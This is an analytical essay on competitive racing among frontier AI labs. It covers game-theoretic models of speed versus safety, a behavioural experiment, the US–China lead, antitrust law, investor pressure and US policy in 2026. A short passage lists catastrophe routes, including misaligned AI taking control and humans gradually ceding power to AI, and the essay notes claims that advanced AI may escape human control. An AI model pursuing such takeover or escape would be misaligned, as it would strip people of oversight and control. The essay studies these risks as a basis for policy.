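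A worse disaster could make the safe design the better choice. Going fast raises a lab's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, which is worth 30, but adds an expected loss of 0.05D, where D is each lab's loss from a disaster. The safe design is better only if 0.05D is more than 30, so D must be more than 600, six times the prize. If the fast design won only 52% of the time, speed would be worth 2 instead of 30, and the threshold would fall to 40. Both labs would then choose the safe design even with the original disaster loss of 100.

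The threshold is so high for two reasons. The first is that each lab ignores the harm its speed does to its rival. If it counted both labs' losses, the threshold would be 300. The second, stronger reason is that the labs are competing for a prize. Speed raises one lab's chance of winning and lowers the other's by the same amount, so it adds nothing to their combined expected winnings. A lab that cared equally about both labs would therefore choose the safe design however small the disaster.

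Labs may race even when they expect to lose by it. If the loss from a disaster is 550, two fast labs expect −5 each, but a lab that switches to the safe design alone expects −7.5. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds the same thing in a model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. As Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could be why some leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in building it. A rule that binds every lab would take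 the labs from 40 to 50.

### When the danger comes from whoever races

The two-lab example assumes that each fast lab adds its own danger. Suppose instead that a single fast lab creates the full 10% chance of disaster and a second adds no more risk. A lab with a fast rival then gains 30 by going fast without adding danger, so the risk of disaster gives it no reason to slow down, however bad the disaster would be.

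*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race in which the loser gets almost nothing and suffers the same catastrophe as the winner, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision about when to deploy. A worse catastrophe only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the set of conditions in which rational competitors deploy at an expected loss. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not work as warnings.

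But this cancellation happens only if the rival is already fast. Against a safe rival, a lab that went fast would add the whole 10%, so the safe design is better once the loss from a disaster exceeds 300. Above that figure, each lab does best by matching the other, so both labs being safe and both being fast are stable outcomes. Tan reports that a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon reaches this more hopeful result, with players holding back when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Their players choose before the race starts, whereas Tan's are already in it.

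The summer of 2026 fits neither model perfectly. The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that warnings have some effect during a race, though both pauses were short and neither depended on a promise from the other company.

Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and having the winner share the prize. In the original two-lab example, if the winner had to give the loser a quarter of the prize, the benefit of going fast would fall from 30 to 15 and the threshold from 600 to 300. An equal split would remove the reason to compete. Nobody can collect damages after an extinction, but Tan argues that liability can still deter developers beforehand, because the carelessness that risks extinction also leads to disasters whose survivors can sue.

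### Close rivals

Much of the later work follows *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The paper models a race in which each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, the winner depends mainly on capability, and a team gains little by reducing safety, as in the version of the two-lab example where the fast design wins only 52% of the time.

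The teams also have a level of enmity, e. At 0 they don't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader chooses

s = Δ / e,

where Δ is its lead over the second team, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a 50% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 gives 90%. The leader wins in both cases. A close second place makes the race dangerous because of what the leader does to stay ahead.

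*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models players who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. When better performance makes safety much harder to achieve, a subsidy that helps the laggard catch up encourages both players to cut corners on safety, and it is better to subsidise the more productive one. A small subsidy to a single player can also reduce safety, but a very large one makes the outcome almost perfectly safe, because competitors can't keep up and the subsidised player can spend its cheap compute on precautions.

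Even helping the more careful developer can backfire. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a player that is much more worried about safety than its competitors usually helps, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more worried often makes things worse. A government would therefore need to know fairly precisely how careful each company is, which is hard to judge from the outside. The model also allows the subsidised player to win outright, but doesn't cover what that player then does with its power.

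With more competitors, the gaps between them are usually smaller. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, each extra firm leads the others to move resources from safety to speed. Armstrong and colleagues find the same, except in some cases where teams know only their own capability. Low-capability teams then take most of the risks, and a larger field makes it less likely that one of them wins. At μ = 10 and full enmity, their formula gives a 1.3% chance of disaster with two teams and 0.5% with five. But at μ = 2, the chance rises from 33% to 67%.

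### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that knowing more about teams' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if all capabilities are public. Knowing that it is weak, or that a rival is close, gives a team a reason to take more risk. When enmity is 0.5 and μ = 1, however, private knowledge is more dangerous than public knowledge, with a 56% chance of disaster compared with 42%.

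Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to advance at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level safety has reached, and it tends to be more likely at any moment when the gap is larger. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β.

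The outcome depends on λ, a summary measure of the danger. The actual rate of disaster changes, and λ is the constant rate that would make racing from the safety level worth the same amount.

| Danger | What the firms can sustain |
| --- | --- |
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| λ between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but no longer racing whatever happens |

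In the middle range, the firms can keep racing even though both would do better by pacing together. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, where the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and λ is 0.9. Pacing together forever is worth 0.40 to each firm, and racing together is worth about 0.345. But a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races gets only 0.340 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then races again. That is about 1.5% less than it gets by racing throughout, so it keeps racing. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain in this model, but a race is still possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

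Firms pace themselves because each knows the other will race if it stops pacing, so each needs to see the other's progress. If safety advances at half of full speed and a company can hide its progress for four months, cheating gives it two months' worth of extra progress before its rival finds out. The longer the delay in detection, the more attractive cheating becomes, and in part of the middle range there is a maximum delay beyond which pacing collapses. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to shorten this delay.

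The two models disagree because their players can do different things with what they know. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only frighten them into cutting safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch their rivals, respond and punish them. Frontier labs are much closer to these firms, because they release models every few months and revise their plans in between. They also know roughly where they stand from public tests, so they can't benefit from ignorance as Armstrong's teams could. Jensen and colleagues report another study in which publishing capabilities reduces risk, except in a very hostile race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. *Information in Risky Technology Races* advises against relying too heavily on any one model, including its own.

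### Safer technology in a race

Making safety easier to achieve usually helps, but competition can use up some of the benefit. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, ask whether breakthroughs in safety always lead to safer AI. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes the model behind the tool, in which each level of safety has a maximum level of performance and a breakthrough lets a company have more of either. A company under competitive pressure may use the breakthrough to increase performance rather than safety, much as a driver with a seat belt may drive a little faster.

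In the two-lab example, the effect of a safety breakthrough depends on how large the loss from a disaster would be. If the loss is 100, both labs are already using the fast design and can't go any faster, so a breakthrough that cuts the risk each fast lab adds from 5% to 1% lowers the total risk from 10% to 2%. If the loss is 1,000, both labs start with the safe design. The same breakthrough raises the loss above which labs choose that design from 600 to 3,000, so both switch to the fast design and the total risk rises from zero to 2%.

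Modeling Cooperation considers an overall rise in risk very unlikely in practice, and the rise here is partly an artefact of giving the labs only two options. The more believable general pattern is that safety research helps most when companies are already going as fast as they can, and helps less when they have been holding back out of fear. This is an argument for combining research with limits on speed, which stop companies from using the added safety to go faster.

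Raising the price of computing power also has mixed effects. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a player's odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to

Xₛ^α / p^θ,

where Xₛ is the compute it spends on safety, p is its performance, and θ measures how much harder performance makes safety. Performance is proportional to Xₚ^β, where Xₚ is the compute spent on it. (These α and β are unrelated to Fudenberg and Koh's.) Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies the odds by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, that is 0.84 when θ is 1.5 and 1.19 when θ is 0.5. More expensive compute therefore makes identical players safer in the first case and less safe in the second. The dividing line is θ = α/β.

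Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that extra resources can either raise or lower the risk, depending on the number of firms. When there are few firms, more resources may give them room to pursue safety as well as speed. A tax on chips is therefore much less certain to reduce the risk than it appears.

### How large the effect could be

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the race. In the model, three labs each choose what share of their compute to spend on capability research during a "takeoff", the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain. If none happens, labs that arrive earlier have better odds of winning a commercial prize.

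Gan calculates how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. If the labs decided together, they would accept a month that cut the cumulative hazard by r, their monthly discount rate. A racing lab requires

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = ½, this comes to about 8.3%, or 33 times the joint requirement. The first term is larger than r because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, and the second is the contest. These are the same two forces as in the two-lab example, and again the contest is much the larger.

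| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs under a rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

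Gan took two inputs, the 18 months and the 75%, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and then chose κ so that three labs would race at that speed. The table shows that the same labs would want to almost stop if they could decide together. Because the speed and the danger are assumed, it isn't evidence that labs are racing this fast or that AI is this dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe started at 25% instead, a common rule would still reduce it to about 4%, but the contest would explain less of the gap (44% on average, compared with 65%).

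When one lab alone adopts the cooperative pace, its rivals slow from 50% to 35% and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. For small changes, however, rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with the rest of what they stand to gain. The University of Chicago article is more optimistic and says that competitors should slow down when one company convincingly commits to caution.

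The labs in Gan's model also respond to any improvement in safety by moving faster, which cancels part of the benefit. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed, but because the labs speed up, it falls only to 66%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in this model it can reduce the risk but won't slow the labs down.

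If labs published every finding immediately, the race between them would slow. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of the research it added to shared knowledge, so the labs would choose the cooperative pace without a rule requiring it. Gan presents this as an ideal case. In practice, labs publish late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can also read the published findings.

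Gan's estimate of κ gives a rough idea of where real design choices might fall in the two-lab example. A one-month head start over a single equal rival gives a 52% chance of winning. A delay of 4.6 months, the earlier central estimate for a design that needs twice the compute, would give the faster rival a 59% chance. The threshold for choosing the safe design would then be about 170. A lead of about a year and a half gives an 80% chance. These figures are tentative because κ comes from an assumed speed and not from any market, but they suggest that a leader who treats each month of delay as losing the race is probably exaggerating.

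### An experiment with people

All of these models assume that companies decide by calculation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) instead studied how people play. The experiment paired participants recruited online and told them to imagine that they ran competing technology companies. The main analysis covers 338 people, 44% of them from South Africa and 11% from Poland.

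In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also gave a higher immediate payoff. If one player chose Unsafe and the other Safe, they earned 2.4 and 0.6 respectively. If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2, and if both chose Safe, each earned 1. The race had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further by the end won a prize of 100, which was split if they tied.

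Players who won or tied then faced a chance of losing everything. That chance was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the maximum risk for their group, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds would have a 40% chance of losing everything.

Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices. The clearest pattern the researchers found afterwards was imitation. When the race was level, a player who had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

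The evidence is weaker for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third in one of the two full statistical models. In the other, the effect was smaller and could easily be chance. Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again when they were ahead. The results suggest that people copy a reckless rival and may also gamble when they are losing.

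Generalizing from these players to the leaders of frontier labs is a big leap. Participants risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster would harm everyone. Two reckless players also earned more per round than two careful ones, so apart from the final gamble, players had little to gain by cooperating. Every pair competed, so the experiment had no comparison group of players without rivals. A chief executive has a board, employees, regulators and a reputation to consider, and has months to decide instead of a few moments. Some of these would restrain a leader who felt behind, but investors might push harder than any opponent in an online game. The experiment is better treated as a reason to check whether labs copy one another's risks, for example by giving up readable reasoning, than as evidence that they do.

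### The case for racing

Supporters of racing usually accept the dilemma and conclude that a country that can't trust its rivals had better win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake in a race with China. In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful".

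*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the argument for racing before arguing against it. The argument has four premises: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else, a country's security depends on who that is, and some rival is racing or will. The paper illustrates the choice with payoffs for two sides. If neither races, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. As in the two-lab example, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does.

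Three further arguments support going faster. Delay postpones the benefits of AI. Safety researchers may need more capable models to study and to help with their work, so slowing AI could also slow safety research. And if AI soon speeds up its own development, a small lead could quickly become a decisive one.

The argument about safety research is the most important, because the case for pacing depends on time making AI safer. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at the same rate however slowly capabilities grow. In Gan's model, labs also learn about safety during a pause, and if they didn't, neither racing labs nor labs under the common rule would slow down at all. In practice, slowing capabilities probably slows safety research without stopping it. Work on monitoring, security and interpretability can continue with existing models, as it did during the pauses of 2026. But some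 faults appear only in more capable models, so researchers would eventually run out of things to find during a long pause.

### The case that racing defeats itself

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against the interests even of the likely winner. They begin by granting all four premises. Racing makes several different catastrophes more likely:

- Misaligned AI takes control.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to dominate the world.
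- A rival starts a war to prevent the other side from getting AGI.
- Rapid change wears down institutions until they collapse.
- People hand over power to AI gradually, under competitive pressure, until they can't take it back.

These dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one does not rule out the others. Only the third arises from the argument for racing itself, because the more convincingly a country's leaders say that AGI will let them dominate everyone, the more reason their rivals have to attack first.

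They then question the premises of the case for racing. Being first may not bring complete domination, which would make winning less valuable. A rival may not be certain to race, and each side's actions affect the other's. International cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could deliver most of the benefits at much lower risk.

Their payoffs only rank the outcomes, but the argument is easier to follow if they are treated as quantities. Suppose the extra danger a side brings on itself by racing lowers its payoff by 1.5. Racing against a side that holds back is then worth 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Racing against a racer is worth 0.5, still more than the 0 from holding back. Each side should therefore hold back if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to race, and race if it thinks the chance is higher. If the danger lowers each side's payoff by more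 than 2, holding back is better whatever the other does.

Whether racing is self-defeating therefore depends on how large the danger is and what each side believes about the other. Beliefs are easier to change than the danger, and inspections can change them more than speeches can. The argument against racing is also stronger for countries than for companies, because two governments can negotiate and verify compliance, and neither will vanish if it comes second. A company that has lost its investors may not get another chance to cooperate.

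Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as basing most decisions about AI on the wish to be first. By that definition, a company can stay near the frontier and invest in a readable, correctable design without racing. The American lead over China is usually measured in months, which leaves some options between an all-out race and giving up.

### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) when all three were at OpenAI. The paper identifies five things that help competitors cooperate, four of which correspond to the payoffs in the two-lab table.

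| Factor | In the two-lab example |
| --- | --- |
| Large shared gains from cooperating | Raise the 50 that two safe labs get |
| Small losses if the other side doesn't cooperate | Raise the 15 |
| Small gains from cheating | Lower the 75 |
| Large shared losses if nobody cooperates | Lower the 40 |
| Trust | A higher chance that the rival is safe |

In the original example, trust makes no difference, because a lab that is certain its rival will be safe still scores higher by cheating (75) than by choosing the safe design (50). Trust starts to matter if penalties cut the score for cheating on a careful rival from 75 to 45. A lab should then choose the safe design when it is at least 83% sure its rival will do the same. If customers or governments also raised a careful lab's score against a reckless rival from 15 to 35, 50% would be enough. Reducing what a company can lose by going first may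 therefore do as much to encourage safe designs as persuading it that its rivals are honest.

Askell and colleagues recommend correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of the work to outside oversight, and rewarding companies that meet higher standards. Markets already reward safer companies to some extent, because customers avoid products they know to be dangerous. But buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and many of the people an accident would harm never bought it.

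They also question whether being first is worth so much. A company that comes second can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the rules to become clear. AI competition may also have no finish line, so a company that misses one release can compete again with the next. OpenAI's quick replacement of GPT-6.1 Astra gives this some support. Speed would still be rewarded, especially when the leading companies are close, but a leader could fall behind on one release and recover.

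## Political, legal and commercial obstacles

Some leaders could slow down or choose a safer design but don't want to, and others want to but can't. New evidence of danger may persuade a senator who doubts the risk, but it won't help a chief executive who already accepts the risk but whose lawyers warn against a deal with rivals. Most of the obstacles are to slowing down rather than to choosing a safer design, since a company can keep its model's reasoning readable without asking anyone. They still affect design, because the safer option often takes longer.

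### The lead over China

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that frontier labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) examines his condition that democracies slow by no more than the lead American companies hold over Chinese projects. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead.

Suppose the United States has a lead of L months and slows to a fraction s of full speed while China carries on as before. The lead then lasts

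L / (1 − s)

months. A three-month lead is gone after three months of complete pause, or after six months at half speed. Either way, the slowdown gains three months.

Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. The American lead is probably shorter than that, so he also wants to lengthen it. He asks the US government to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. He believes such measures could lengthen the lead significantly over the next three to five years.

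#### How long the lead is

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of how far Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail American models. On 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a public American model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grew only because 29 more days had passed, so the estimate depends partly on the measurement date. Raschka compares only public models, and labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

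Other estimates are longer. Amodei's upper range, mentioned earlier, was 6 to 12 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months, as export controls and a crackdown on distillation put pressure on Chinese labs.

Some analysts measure the gap in performance instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. These percentages don't help much in deciding how far to slow down, because nobody can say whether a 3% gap takes a month or a year to close. Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September,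 according to the Associated Press report *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026).

If the lead is between three and nine months, the United States could run at half speed for between six and eighteen months before China caught up. But all these figures describe the gap while American labs are going at full speed. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the relevant gap is the one that would exist if American labs slowed down. Some Chinese capability is home-grown, and some comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other routes. Progress that comes from the United States would slow along with the American labs.

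If American labs lead by L months and slow to a fraction s of their current speed, the lead lasts L / (h(1 − s)) months, where h is the share of China's progress that is home-grown and the rest is assumed to keep pace with the American labs. If h were one half, a hypothetical figure, a three-month lead at half speed would last a year, instead of the six months it would last if all of China's progress were home-grown. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because Chinese labs could keep learning from existing American models.

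#### Compute as a second lead

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that chips matter more than a few months of research. American chips have about nine times the total computing power of China's, and a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this lets the American lab do research about 1.9 times as fast, since extra compute doesn't speed up research in proportion. An American lab that had used up its lead could therefore keep level with its Chinese counterpart using a fraction of its chips.

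Chips not used for research could run AI for businesses and the military. With China's total compute as 1 unit, America's is 9. If China used half of its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other uses and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If four American labs each matched China's research compute separately, the ratio would still be 14 to 1.

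The argument depends on export controls continuing to work. It also applies to countries, not companies, because a lab that slows down alone still faces American rivals with plenty of chips. I find Parrack's other two points at least as persuasive. OpenAI had already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so it had gained less from rushing than it seemed. A research lead is also worth little if a foreign government can steal the weights or the algorithms, so time spent on security helps protect the lead.

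#### Objections to the China argument

Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Amodei argues that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. Drones also require factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers, which a better benchmark score doesn't supply.

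He also finds it contradictory that Amodei says in his writing on safety that advanced AI may escape human control, but assumes in his writing on China that the same systems will obey the state that built them.

These are good reasons to ask for a specific threat. Bauschard gives one himself, a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways American systems couldn't detect or repair. A government worried about that could put more money into cyber defence and slow down elsewhere. The objection is weaker if supporters of racing are right that a small general lead could quickly become decisive.

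China's response was hostile. The foreign ministry called Amodei's warning "fearmongering" (Associated Press, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The commerce ministry called his essay further proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). In Chinese state media, the policy observer Xiang Ligang said that Amodei wants both to secure China's cooperation on pacing and to hold China back, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models (Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026).

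Xiang has identified a real difficulty, though state media have their own reasons for raising it. Export controls lengthen the lead that lets the United States slow down without being overtaken, but they also make China less willing to slow down.

Cooperation may still be possible, however. China's state security minister has publicly warned that AI could threaten the country through cyberattacks and political disinformation. After the Chinese president's visit to Washington in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks the easiest agreement would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thinks joint testing before release would be harder, and a speed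 limit on recursive self-improvement harder still.

Rivalry with China mainly constrains governments. A president who wanted to slow the whole industry would have to consider it, though better security, lasting chip controls or a treaty with inspections would each give that president more freedom to act. When a president doesn't want to slow the industry, China is the reason. Donald Trump told reporters in September that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

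### Competition law

AI labs could escape their race by agreeing to slow down together, but American antitrust law may forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. AI companies compete largely by offering better models, so an agreement to improve them more slowly looks like a restraint on competition.

Good motives may not be a defence under antitrust law. In the *National Society of Professional Engineers* case of 1978, an association argued that it had forbidden its members to compete on price because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says the decision arguably prevents regulators from weighing safety against lost competition.

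On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs call this an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they seek an injunction and triple damages. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers.

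The plaintiffs haven't proved any of this, and they don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. But they treat Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. If that argument succeeds, leaders will avoid asking in public whether a safety agreement is legal.

A company that slows down or chooses a more readable design on its own breaks no antitrust law, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. A joint promise never to sell models with latent reasoning would be riskier, since it would limit what each company could offer. Sharing a method of monitoring agents would probably be much safer. Competition law is thus an obstacle for leaders who will slow down only if their rivals do too.

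The government could permit such agreements, or make them unnecessary, in several ways.

| Government action | Effect | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exemption passed by Congress | Protects a defined kind of agreement from antitrust suits | Hard to pass, and hard to correct later |
| Business review letter from the Justice Department, or advisory opinion from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Tells companies whether the agency expects to challenge a particular agreement | Doesn't stop private lawsuits |
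| Law that limits every lab | Companies obey the law and need no agreement | Requires Congress to settle the limits |

Some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Most of the experts consulted by the Chamber, a business lobby, opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One mentioned the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

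The officials who would have to help are also sceptical. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Asking for both can be sincere, because a company that fears a race could reasonably want either a rule for everyone or permission to make an agreement.

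The companies may also have more freedom than they suggest. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes allow a good deal of joint safety work. Altman evidently thought so too. A lab that cites the law as its reason for not working with rivals should have to explain which of these routes it tried.

### Money

A chief executive who slows AI development has to answer to investors. Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that in September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. He thinks the market's reaction would discourage even leaders who sincerely want to slow down. AI stocks fell in the week after the labs' leaders called for a slowdown.

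By then OpenAI had already postponed its public offering. Altman cited safety concerns, and the company said it would not go public in 2026 while its safety work continued. The delay temporarily spares OpenAI the demands of public shareholders, which shows that a willing leader can reduce this pressure by accepting a delay in raising money. But OpenAI still has private investors, and Anthropic went ahead with its own listing.

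Spending on data centres also puts pressure on politicians. Martin cites a projection that investment in AI could reach 2.5% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in 2027. If a slowdown cut that investment by a fifth (an illustrative figure), the direct loss would be 0.5% of GDP, enough to concern any president. But a limit on training doesn't have to reduce investment that much, because companies also use their chips to run finished models for customers, and Parrack's version of pacing would let them continue.

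The commercial pressure for speed would ease if every lab had to follow the same rule, because investors could no longer move their money to a faster lab. It would also ease if customers paid more for reliability. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, suggested to the Associated Press that people should judge AI companies the way they judge airlines, by whether flights arrive on time and don't crash.

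Competition for staff already pushes companies toward safer practices to some extent. When new employees join because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, but it is plausible because a lab can lose a valuable researcher much sooner than a court can rule against it.

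Political spending can also keep leaders unwilling to act. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political action committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safeguards. A member of Congress who backs a speed limit can therefore expect help from part of the industry and well-funded opposition from another.

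A more cynical view is that warnings about AI are good for business. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese researcher who once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that describing AI as decisive for civilisation turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure" and raises its valuation. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. A company could profit from sounding alarmed, but it is harder to see how it profits from postponing a share offering or training run, so such delays are better evidence of what its leaders believe.

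### The administration's doctrine

The Trump administration at first left AI companies alone, and many of them had counted on that. By June 2026 it was proposing to vet new models, and some in the industry wished for a return to the previous administration's style of regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). The vetting is officially voluntary. An executive order that month called for a framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement, Lawfare explained in October. Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice, because the government had meanwhile used export controls to withdraw Anthropic's newest models. The White House accord of September is also voluntary.

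Officials and advisers have given three main reasons for preferring voluntary measures. One is competition with China. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that keeping the American lead is critical, and Trump opposes any slowdown that might shrink it.

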